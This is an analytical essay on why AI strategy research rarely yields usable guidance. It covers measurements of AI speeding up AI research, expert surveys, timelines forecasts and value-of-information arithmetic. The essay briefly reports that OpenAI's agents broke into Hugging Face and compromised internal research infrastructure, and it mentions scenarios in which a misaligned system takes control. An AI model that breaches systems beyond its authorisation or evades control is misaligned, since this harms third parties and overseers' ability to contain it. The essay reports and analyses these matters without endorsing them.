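# Why research on AI strategy seldom becomes usable guidance for decision-makers

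## AI strategy research and the decisions it is meant to inform

AI strategy research is the study of how the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence may unfold, meant to inform what governments, AI companies and funders do about it. Typical questions are how soon such systems will come, whether one company or country could pull far ahead of the rest, and which laws or agreements would make a catastrophe less likely. Unlike most academic study of technology, the field has a practical test. In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) defines strategy as research to inform interventions toward a particular goal, and judges a plan by how much it improves important decisions when someone tries to carry it out. Much of the work falls short because it ends in a list of open questions, a range of dates or a map of scenarios, from which a minister or company head cannot tell what to do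 differently.

Technical safety researchers work on the AI systems themselves, for example by looking for a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users. A strategy researcher asks whether a company should hold back a release until such a method exists, and what happens if its rivals don't wait. People who draft laws start later, once somebody has decided, for example, that companies must report dangerous incidents, and they work out who reports what to whom. These kinds of work overlap. Stein-Perlman counts developing government policies as part of strategy, and technical work also informs strategy, since a good causal account of how an AI system could cause a disaster also shows where someone could intervene.

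Think tanks and university centres do much of this research, and some organisations are both, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Funders do some of it themselves to decide what to fund. AI companies also employ people to do it. For example, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), a team of nine at Google DeepMind, argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that developers should measure how "jagged" a model is, meaning how far it matches experts at one task and fails at another that most people find simple. They think the measure would help with governance as well as engineering.

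Stein-Perlman lists the audiences the research should reach: AI companies, states (the United States above all), organisations that set standards, suppliers of computing power, and the community of people already worried about AI risk. Their powers differ greatly. A state can regulate, fund research, sign a treaty or nationalise a company. A company can delay a release, open itself to an outside auditor, or agree with a rival to avoid certain kinds of system. What should be done about AI therefore depends on who would do it, and a legislature may be unable to act on a finding that matters to a standards body.

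In AI strategy research, transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the views behind them can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

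A crux is a question whose answer would change which course of action someone favours. If two people disagree by ten years about when transformative AI will arrive but still back the same law, the date is not a crux for either of them. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single project or law. An example is "get every leading company to publish how much AI speeds up its research". Strategic clarity means knowing which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Stein-Perlman thought the lack of it was a bottleneck in 2023, because a community without it cannot make good use of its labour, influence and money.

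### From question to decision

Before a piece of strategy research changes anything, five things have to happen:

1. Someone names an uncertainty.
2. Someone ties it to a choice, so that one answer favours one action and a different answer favours another.
3. Researchers narrow the uncertainty, or at least put bounds on it.
4. Someone puts the result in a form that reaches the person deciding, in time and in terms that person can use.
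5. The person acts on it.

The steps don't always happen in the numbered order. A legislator with a vote next month may start with the choice and then look for the relevant uncertainty. Deciding to leave things alone also counts as acting if the research was the reason.

Research can inform a decision only if no step on the path is missing. Published lists of open questions mostly stop at the naming step. A precise forecast that bears on no choice has no value of information, the term for how much better a decision should turn out if the answer comes first. A decisive finding has no effect if no official reads the paper. The risks of failure at each step also compound. If, purely for illustration, each of the five steps goes well 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of research efforts complete all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Perfecting only the narrowing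 step raises that to about 41%.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

An example makes the path from research to decisions easier to see. AI companies now delegate a good part of their own research to AI. If better models help build still better models, each advance could speed up the next, a process the field calls recursive self-improvement. One current question is how far this process has gone.

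Identifying the uncertainty has been the easy part of this research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, defines the automation of AI research and development (R&D) as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. It describes two views of where this automation is heading. Some observers think full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid rise in capabilities and less human ability to understand or control the results. Others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

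Some decisions also depend on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The largest, raised in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, is whether the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as they approach recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a numerical test in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the rulebook for handling dangerous capabilities at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research,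 and when AI automation, rather than growth in computing power ("compute") or other inputs, is a plausible cause. A speedup of 2.5 times would meet the test's condition on rate, but a speedup of 1.5 times would not.

Most of the effort in 2026 has gone into narrowing the research questions. On 18 November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the inputs, process and outputs of its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October coding agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate was 35%, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and at 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users.

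None of these is a measure of research speed. An agent can finish half the tasks it gets without speeding up research, if the other half was always the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, made much the same point on 6 September. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI still expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that agents do worst become the new bottleneck and because experiments need compute. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute.

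In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI R&D, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu made the remarks to the Financial Times about a run of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that he did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

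This may be a reversal, or both statements could be true. A laboratory can automate enough of the work to release four variants in five weeks while a given gain in ability still takes as long as before. An outsider can't tell which is the case because "major factor" isn't quantified.

The most direct attempt to measure how much AI R&D is accelerating is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis give estimates from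 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Even a firm "twice as fast" could be misread, because the size of a speed-up depends on where one measures it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster algorithmic progress must be for overall progress to double. Capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to more than double to make up the difference. It must be 2.5 times as fast if compute had supplied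 a third of the old growth, and three times as fast if compute had supplied half. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Algorithmic progress in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to very roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. "AI has doubled the pace of progress" and "AI makes each researcher ten times faster" can therefore both be true of the same company at the same time. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, though self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided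 little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Research results must also reach decision-makers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company hedged more in a confidential version, giving a central estimate just under two, which it suspected was too high, but adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Because the company's own threshold is two, decision-makers might respond very differently if they were told that the speed-up was about two rather than not yet two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR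 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check the evidence on the acceleration because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had compromised the company's own research infrastructure, not because of any estimate of research speed. Anthropic has meanwhile stated, in its filing for a public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has.

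### What three decision-makers would still need to know

A regulator considering limits on this kind of research needs to know the cause of the speed-up at least as much as its size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute separately lowers AI's own share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In that model, ten times the labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both makes it ten times as fast. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict R&D compute. The case for such rules depends on how much of the acceleration comes from compute,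 which company records of compute spending would largely settle but success rates on research tasks would not.

The regulator would also want to know whether a limit would be effective. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power going to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reported in September that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A rule about one class of model may therefore only shift work to others. A more basic problem is the lack of a common measure. OpenAI reports the share of tasks that agents complete, Google reports whether the whole process has sped up, and METR's figure for Anthropic is a ratio of growth rates. Legislators writing a law that takes effect at "significant acceleration" would have to choose one of these, and Lorica points out that it is not clear what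 should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

The OpenAI figures are more useful to a company executive than to anyone else, but the decision they inform is a modest one, to let agents watch the training runs and keep people on the serving code. They help much less with the decision about slowing down. For that, the executive needs to know whether safety work is speeding up as fast as everything else, which OpenAI says it cannot assume, what competitors would do during a pause, and whether the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's result to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year off, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. An executive with one year to prepare should spend very differently from one with five, and the ratio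 of this year's pace to an earlier one is compatible with either timeline.

The facts funders lack are mostly about what their money would buy. The heaviest users of agents among OpenAI's researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Over 250 working days that is nearly $6 million for one person, which few grants to independent safety researchers could cover. Funders therefore need to know two things that an overall success rate doesn't measure: how much of the benefit remains at a tenth of the spending, and whether agents help as much with safety research as with making models more capable.

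The funder might instead pay for a second assessment like METR's, at another company. The one at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Whether another would be worth the money depends heavily on how much the company would let the assessors publish, so a sensible grantmaker would get the publication terms in writing first.

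## What researchers have listed as uncertain and where the lists stop

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a personal account of why, since about 2015, the foundation had found too few grants that looked good enough to make. He named three bottlenecks. Very few people shared the foundation's longtermist outlook, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations, and fewer still also had the skills for the work. The foundation lacked the strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals would do much good, or any good. It also struggled to define research projects that would supply this clarity even if done by people who did not share its outlook.

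The bottlenecks make one another worse. If the foundation had a clear goal, it could pay any competent team to pursue it, longtermist or not. But finding the goal takes research, and the foundation couldn't assign that research to an economics department, because nobody could define precisely enough what the economists should study.

After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, a problem known as sign uncertainty. The veterans disagreed about whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) more or less likely. They also disagreed about whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system with human values if they built it with roughly current methods. Muehlhauser thought agreement might even have declined over the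 previous few years, perhaps partly because the field had more veterans.

In the meantime, Open Philanthropy funded strategy research, the few goals it thought clearly worth pursuing, such as certain kinds of technical safety research, and scholarships, career advice and training. Muehlhauser similarly advised individuals to build skills and credibility so they could help during a "crunch time" of one to twenty years when the most important decisions might be made. He guessed that such a period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. This guidance is usable and accounts for the uncertainty, but because it consists of preparing and waiting, it loses value if the crunch time comes early. For example, someone who began a three-year law degree in the autumn of 2021 would have had little more than two years in practice by now.

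Muehlhauser also warned that several people, himself included, had spent years trying to work out which goals to pursue, and that it wasn't clear they knew much more than when they started. He thought it was very hard to do such research in a way that is likely to be correct, convinces other people and is thorough enough to guide action.

A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions found this surprising because, as far as they could see, almost nobody had tried. They asked where the lists of plausible goals, scenario plans and tabletop exercises were. People at several research organisations had told the commenter that nobody was doing this work. The commenter had also found it fairly easy to identify a sensible goal, that key people should be well equipped to make good decisions about AI when the time comes, and to derive policies from it, such as clear lines of responsibility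 when armed forces buy AI.

Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work existed privately, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean towards its conclusions. He added that even the commenter's goal lacked general support, in some cases because people thought it harmless but unimportant. Muehlhauser and the commenter could both be right. If the exercises were in private documents, outsiders would think the field had never tried them, and could not check them or build on them. But if the exercises had failed because readers rejected their premises, doing more of them would not have helped much.

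### Asking the experts

The following year, the think tank Rethink Priorities made a public attempt at one of these exercises, its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), commissioned by Open Philanthropy. In October and November 2022, it wrote to 229 people it thought knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and could suggest others. They also estimated the risk and gave their timelines and their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results.

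The central question was about funding, so the answers were directly relevant to a choice that Open Philanthropy faced. They were harder for other readers to get. The public announcement described the questions but not the results, which were in an online folder that people had to ask to see and whose contents were subject to a sharing policy. When a reader asked why, a member of the team at Rethink Priorities referred to the reasons given in the report and added that everyone who asked had received access, generally within 24 hours. The team later kept the sharing policy but opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had reached the limit on how many people could have individual access.

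The survey also dated quickly. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, just as the answers were in, and by the time the results appeared in March 2023 politicians were paying attention to AI in a way few respondents could have planned for. One of the survey's authors at Rethink Priorities acknowledged that new policy opportunities had opened since and that readers might notice odd omissions. The author still thought it worked as a second-level introduction to AI strategy, and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists. That is useful, but modest for a project meant to inform funders, policymakers and AI companies. The ratings also don't show what experts disagree about. If half of them want money to go to a goal and half don't, a funder has to know the source of the disagreement before further research could help.

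Interviews are better at bringing out reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews that a researcher held between March 2023 and February 2024. Each expert was asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what should be done and what mistakes the field had made. Seven expected something close to a large language model with improvements, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned system takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Not every topic came up in every interview, so these are counts of who raised a view rather than votes.

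One question nearly connected the uncertainty to a decision. The interviewer asked the experts to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. They mostly named technical solutions, a culture of safety among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. A legislator can't vote for "sensible regulation" without knowing what it contains. The experts also disagreed about the community's past mistakes. Some blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies and so fuelling a race, others for calling for an unhelpful pause.

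The sample also has gaps. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic group that many interviewees criticised. A few experts objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time thinking about how their work might have an impact.

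Both projects have ended. Other surveys have asked about specific measures. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. About 98% at least somewhat agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a system, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people may use it, and have testers try to make it misbehave. So people who disagree about whether AI progress should be faster or slower may still agree that somebody should test a model before release.

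A list of fifty measures that experts approve is much more useful to an AI company than a list of open questions. However, an executive who can afford only ten of them this year still has to choose, whereas the respondents could agree to another measure without giving one up. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) goes further by turning an expert survey into policy recommendations guided by outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency.

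The people consulted have changed too. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) included European policymakers in a two-round Delphi study, in which participants answer, see a summary of the others' answers and answer again. They looked for tensions in European AI governance as well as agreement. For funders, Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* reviews 34 areas of work and identifies 77 organisations. Rethink Priorities commissioned the scan to find neglected opportunities. Muehlhauser had moved on to proposals by April 2023, when he published twelve "tentative" ideas for US AI policy.

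### Research for a known user

Open Philanthropy paid others to reduce its uncertainty, and its own staff worked on it too. It lists Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines and Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative among its staff's key writings. By Muehlhauser's count, the foundation's timelines reports ran to about 355,000 words.

Cotra's report, known as Bio Anchors, estimates the human brain's computing power at around 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and supposes that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large. From this and several other starting points, it derives how much computation training such a model would take, a range that spans about 22 orders of magnitude. It then forecasts when someone could afford the training, given trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and willingness to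 spend. The median forecast was about 2050.

Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked Cotra which decisions depended on the forecast. Cotra said the foundation cared most about whether there was a good case that transformative AI had a substantial chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years, rather than about the median date. If so, it would give AI a larger share of its money and could make more specific bets, because it could guess which companies would build the technology and how. If there had been no plausible route within 30 years, Cotra would have expected a shift towards slower projects such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and broad education, with much less said about AI in particular.

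Few pieces of AI strategy research have had such a clear link between answer and action. Cotra found a plausible case for 10 to 20 years, which the foundation had already been betting on, so the research confirmed its priorities when it could have changed them. That has some value, since a foundation can act more boldly on a belief it has checked and argue for it more persuasively. But when Filan asked how much the report had helped with Cotra's next task, finding technical research projects to fund, Cotra said that its content had not been all that valuable, but that the understanding of machine learning and the contacts with researchers gained from writing it had helped.

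In an interview released in 2026, Cotra told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that most decisions on technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 seemed to be based on rules of thumb about people, such as whether someone was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Cotra had worked at the foundation for more than six years before leading on a grant. That first happened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, leaving hundreds of people without money that FTX's foundation had promised them. Cotra then made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. If most grants depended on the applicant's qualities, not many can have depended on when transformative AI would arrive. Any larger effect of the timelines work would have been on how much money went to AI overall.

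Cotra wanted grants to rest on a worked-out reason for thinking that each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover. The clearest result was a call in late 2023 for harder and more realistic tests of AI agents, which led to about $25 million in grants. Cotra also explained to Wiblin why a foundation might reasonably decline to work this way. Forming a view of each research direction takes a lot of time, during which the money goes unspent. The question is still uncertain at the end, so the foundation divides its money among several directions, as it would have done anyway. Cotra replied that the preparation changes the details of the decisions, for instance by letting a funder help researchers improve their proposals, but conceded that this was hard to defend and that the first attempt had not been a wild success.

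The demand for deep research depended heavily on Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation's AI work and wanted thorough answers on timelines and on how AI might take over. Cotra thought that other leaders would probably have left such research to outside institutes. When Karnofsky left in 2023, some of the demand went too. Even before then, according to Cotra, Karnofsky had been interested in the results but had not fitted them into a larger plan. In 2025, Cotra worked for a new director who needed particular answers and was going to use them, which Cotra described as a new way to work after nine years at the foundation. Having a named user evidently isn't enough if the user has no decision to make that depends on the answer. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports an almost entirely new leadership team and a rise of more than 50% in total giving that year, so the organisation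 that now spends the money differs considerably from the one that commissioned the reports.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the forecast's disputed premises held up, but its headline date now looks about twenty years too late. The main error was in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the subject Cotra had admitted to researching least. The model assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the actual rate was nearer 200%. The forecast still gave the right answer to the foundation's own question, which was whether 10 to 20 years was plausible. A reader who used it only to answer that question would have done far better than one who planned around 2050.

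### Why one answer depends on several others

Whether a government should try to slow AI down depends on how fast AI would change the world otherwise, whether researchers would use the extra time to make systems safer, and whether other countries would slow down too. Each of these raises further questions. For example, extra time is worth more if alignment is hard but solvable than if it is easy or impossible, and a rival's response depends partly on how far behind it believes it is.

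Cotra told Wiblin that reasonable people who want to speed AI up tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe think AI may overturn society within a few years or even months, and would like to stretch that to 10 years. The two groups campaign for opposite policies, but they may want a similar pace. A study of the ideal pace would therefore do little to settle the argument, because they mostly disagree about what will happen by default.

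The default pace is no easier to establish. Informed estimates of what AI will add to economic growth run from 0.3 percentage points a year to rates above 1,000%. People who expect a small effect point out that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% for over a century, through electricity, television and computers. Others point out that growth has sped up many times in the last 10,000 years, and argue that it could do so again once AI and robots can do all the work of making more AI and robots. The two sides have argued at length without converging, partly because each has a ready explanation of why the other is wrong. METR's measurements at Anthropic are relevant to the software part of this dispute, but the questions about chips, factories and robots remain open.

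Single studies reduce uncertainty about a policy slowly. If a policy's merits depend on five yes-or-no questions, there are 32 possible combinations of answers. A study that settles one question beyond doubt still leaves 16, and the policy may be good in some and bad in others. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the field's work into clarifying problems, identifying options and prescribing policies, and describes the prescriptions as resting on particular views of the problems and options. A minister who accepts a proposal also accepts those views, often without being aware of them.

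In a 2017 essay, the manager of the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called for "disentanglement research" to break such problems into questions that ordinary specialists could study, and argued that most policy work would have to wait until this succeeded. It was unclear, for example, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents, and a law is difficult to reverse soon after it passes. The author no longer endorses the essay. One objection at the time was that much of AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, which clever outsiders can't deduce. Similarly, ten outsiders theorising about a hospital would produce ideas that an experienced doctor could dismiss in minutes. Muehlhauser partly agrees, advising most people to work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both,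 before attempting strategy research.

Muehlhauser cites a series of papers by Saif Khan at CSET on the computer chip supply chain as an example of how research can make progress on entangled questions. After five papers, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether the series was making strategic progress. By about the eighth, some two years in, Khan had examined most of the premises and likely objections, and the papers together made a solid though still uncertain case for a particular set of policies. Muehlhauser concluded that papers of under a hundred pages seldom add much to strategic understanding on their own. A critic instead concluded from the same series that short papers work well because other people can find mistakes early. Muehlhauser agreed that progress can come in small pieces, but said this almost never happens when different authors build on each other's work, because so much of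 what Khan learned from the early papers went into the later ones without being written down.

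## Which uncertainties would change a decision if resolved

Strategy researchers can't answer every question on their lists, and many of the answers would leave everyone doing what they already planned to do. The value of information is a way to find the questions worth paying for. It is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best choice available now:

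value of information = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a, s)] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a, s)]

Here, a is an action, s is a state of the world, U is the payoff, and E is an average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second term, the decision-maker doesn't know the state and picks the action with the best average payoff. The value can't fall below zero, because someone who learns the state can ignore it. It is zero when the same action is best in every state.

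Health economists routinely calculate whether resolving an uncertainty would change a decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) works through a model in which air pollution from transport falls by half, preventing an estimated 118 to 806 strokes a year (95% interval). Suppose a city will adopt any plan that it expects to prevent more than 100 strokes a year. The whole interval is above 100, so a better estimate would almost certainly leave the decision unchanged. If the threshold were 400, the same interval would extend both above and below it, and a better estimate could be very valuable because it might change the decision.

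Some studies estimate how much money it would be worth to resolve the uncertainty behind a decision. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* does this for U@Uni, a health programme for new students. Removing all uncertainty about whether to develop and implement the programme was worth £39 per person, or £18.3 million for everyone who started university in the UK in 2012, which is the most society should pay for further evidence. The two unknowns that mattered most were the programme's effect on physical activity and the chance that non-smokers would take up smoking without it. For the narrower decision about rolling the programme out, removing all uncertainty was worth only £1.71 per person.

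AI strategy lacks the inputs for a calculation like this. The decision-maker must be willing to convert every outcome into one unit, as British health officials do when they judge treatments against a price of about £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. There is no comparable price for a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe. An invented example can still show which features of a decision make resolving an uncertainty valuable.

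### A worked example

Suppose a government agency thinks there is a 40% chance that AI timelines are short. It can wait, or it can prepare now by hiring people and drafting emergency plans. Preparing would help a lot if timelines are short and waste some money if they are long.

| Action | Payoff if timelines are short (probability 0.4) | Payoff if timelines are long (probability 0.6) | Expected payoff |
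|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | −2 | 2.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

With no further information, the agency should prepare, for an expected payoff of 2.8. If it could first learn whether timelines are short or long, it would prepare if they are short and wait if they are long, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. That information is therefore worth 5.8 − 2.8 = 3.0. All of this value comes from the case where timelines are long, because only then would the information change the agency's decision. Waiting instead of preparing would raise its payoff from −2 to 3, a gain of 5 with a probability of 0.6, which is 3.0 in expectation.

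If p is the probability of short timelines, preparing yields 12p − 2 and waiting yields 3 − 3p. The two are equal when p is one third, not far below the agency's estimate of 40%. A modest drop in that estimate would therefore reverse its decision, so learning whether timelines are short is worth a lot. If the estimate were 90%, learning this would be worth only 0.5.

The agency might also be able to build capacity, for example by training officials and setting up a team that can test AI models. The payoff would be 8 if timelines are short and 2.5 if they are long, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.7. Preparing is still better if timelines are short, and waiting is still better if they are long, so the expected payoff with perfect information remains 5.8. But the best expected payoff without it has risen to 4.7, so learning whether timelines are short is now worth only 1.1.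 Without that information, building capacity is the best choice for any probability of short timelines from about 6% to 69%.

Many real disagreements about timelines fit inside a range that wide. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Ord also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. The two definitions differ somewhat, but if "short" means before the spring of 2031, Kokotajlo's probability is roughly one half and Ord's is one fifth. If the agency has only the first two options, Kokotajlo should advise it to prepare and Ord should advise it to wait. Once the agency can also build capacity, both should recommend that, and they should still recommend it if a year of argument brings them both to 35%.

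This agreement depends on the payoffs. If new capacity took so long to become useful that its payoff on short timelines was only 5, it would be the best choice only from about 9% to 47%, and Kokotajlo would go back to recommending preparation. The agency might then learn more from studying how quickly a new testing team becomes useful than from another timelines report. Jackson and colleagues describe a measure for such comparisons, the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the most that further research on a single unknown could be worth.

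Perfect information is also an upper limit that AI strategy research will rarely approach. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will remain. Waiting for the answer therefore usually means choosing the "wait" row of the table. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, Ord says that treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual is a common mistake.

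A realistic study shifts the probability without settling the question. Suppose a study is equally likely to move the agency's probability from 40% to 20% or to 60%. If the agency can only prepare or wait, it would wait at 20%, for an expected 2.4, and prepare at 60%, for an expected 5.2. The average is 3.8, so the study is worth 1.0. If the agency can also build capacity, it would do so after either result, so the study is worth nothing.

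The study would still have taught the agency something, and some researchers score questions by that alone. In *CruxBench*, funded by Coefficient Giving, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to propose cruxes for 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each crux had to resolve within a 30-day window. The team compared the market's average prices in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after the crux resolved, and gave higher scores to cruxes that moved the price more. They also call their measure the value of information, but define it as the expected fall in uncertainty, in bits. By that definition, the agency's study is worth about 0.12 bits whether or not the agency can build capacity. The measure is useful for finding out what a forecast depends on, but a funder who ranked research by it could end up paying for answers that affect no decision.

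Models struggled to find informative questions even by the easier standard. The strongest ones tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.90), so this year's newer models would probably do better. But market prices gave the researchers feedback within a month, which isn't possible for a question about the world in 2035.

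Some recent lists of questions start much closer to a decision. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. This matters to funders because much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth is tied to AI. A funder could respond by selling shares now or setting aside cash. One person who commented on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would be higher if anything. Another comment suggested that money for AI safety might be worth much less after a crash. If so, a funder might reasonably keep the shares whether the chance of a crash is 10% or 25%. That funder's decision depends more on how useful a dollar would be after a crash, which is a question for people who run safety projects more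 than for forecasters.

### Answers that arrive late or go unbelieved

The 3.0 in the first version of the example is correct only if the agency gets the answer before it decides, and then acts on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the answer arrives in time and, if it does, a 20% chance that the agency believes it. Otherwise the agency does what it would have done without the research. The expected value of the research falls to 3.0 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18.

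The answer in this example is already perfect, so better research can't add anything. Doubling the chance that the agency believes it would double the value to 0.36. Finishing sooner would help in the same way, and a rougher answer might well be worth more if it came before the vote. Chemical assessors face a similar trade-off because a more thorough toxicity test takes longer and costs more, while people remain exposed. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* therefore counts a test's duration and cost as well as the uncertainty it would remove.

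The risk that work will come too late is often tolerable on its own. In Forethought's newsletter version of *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

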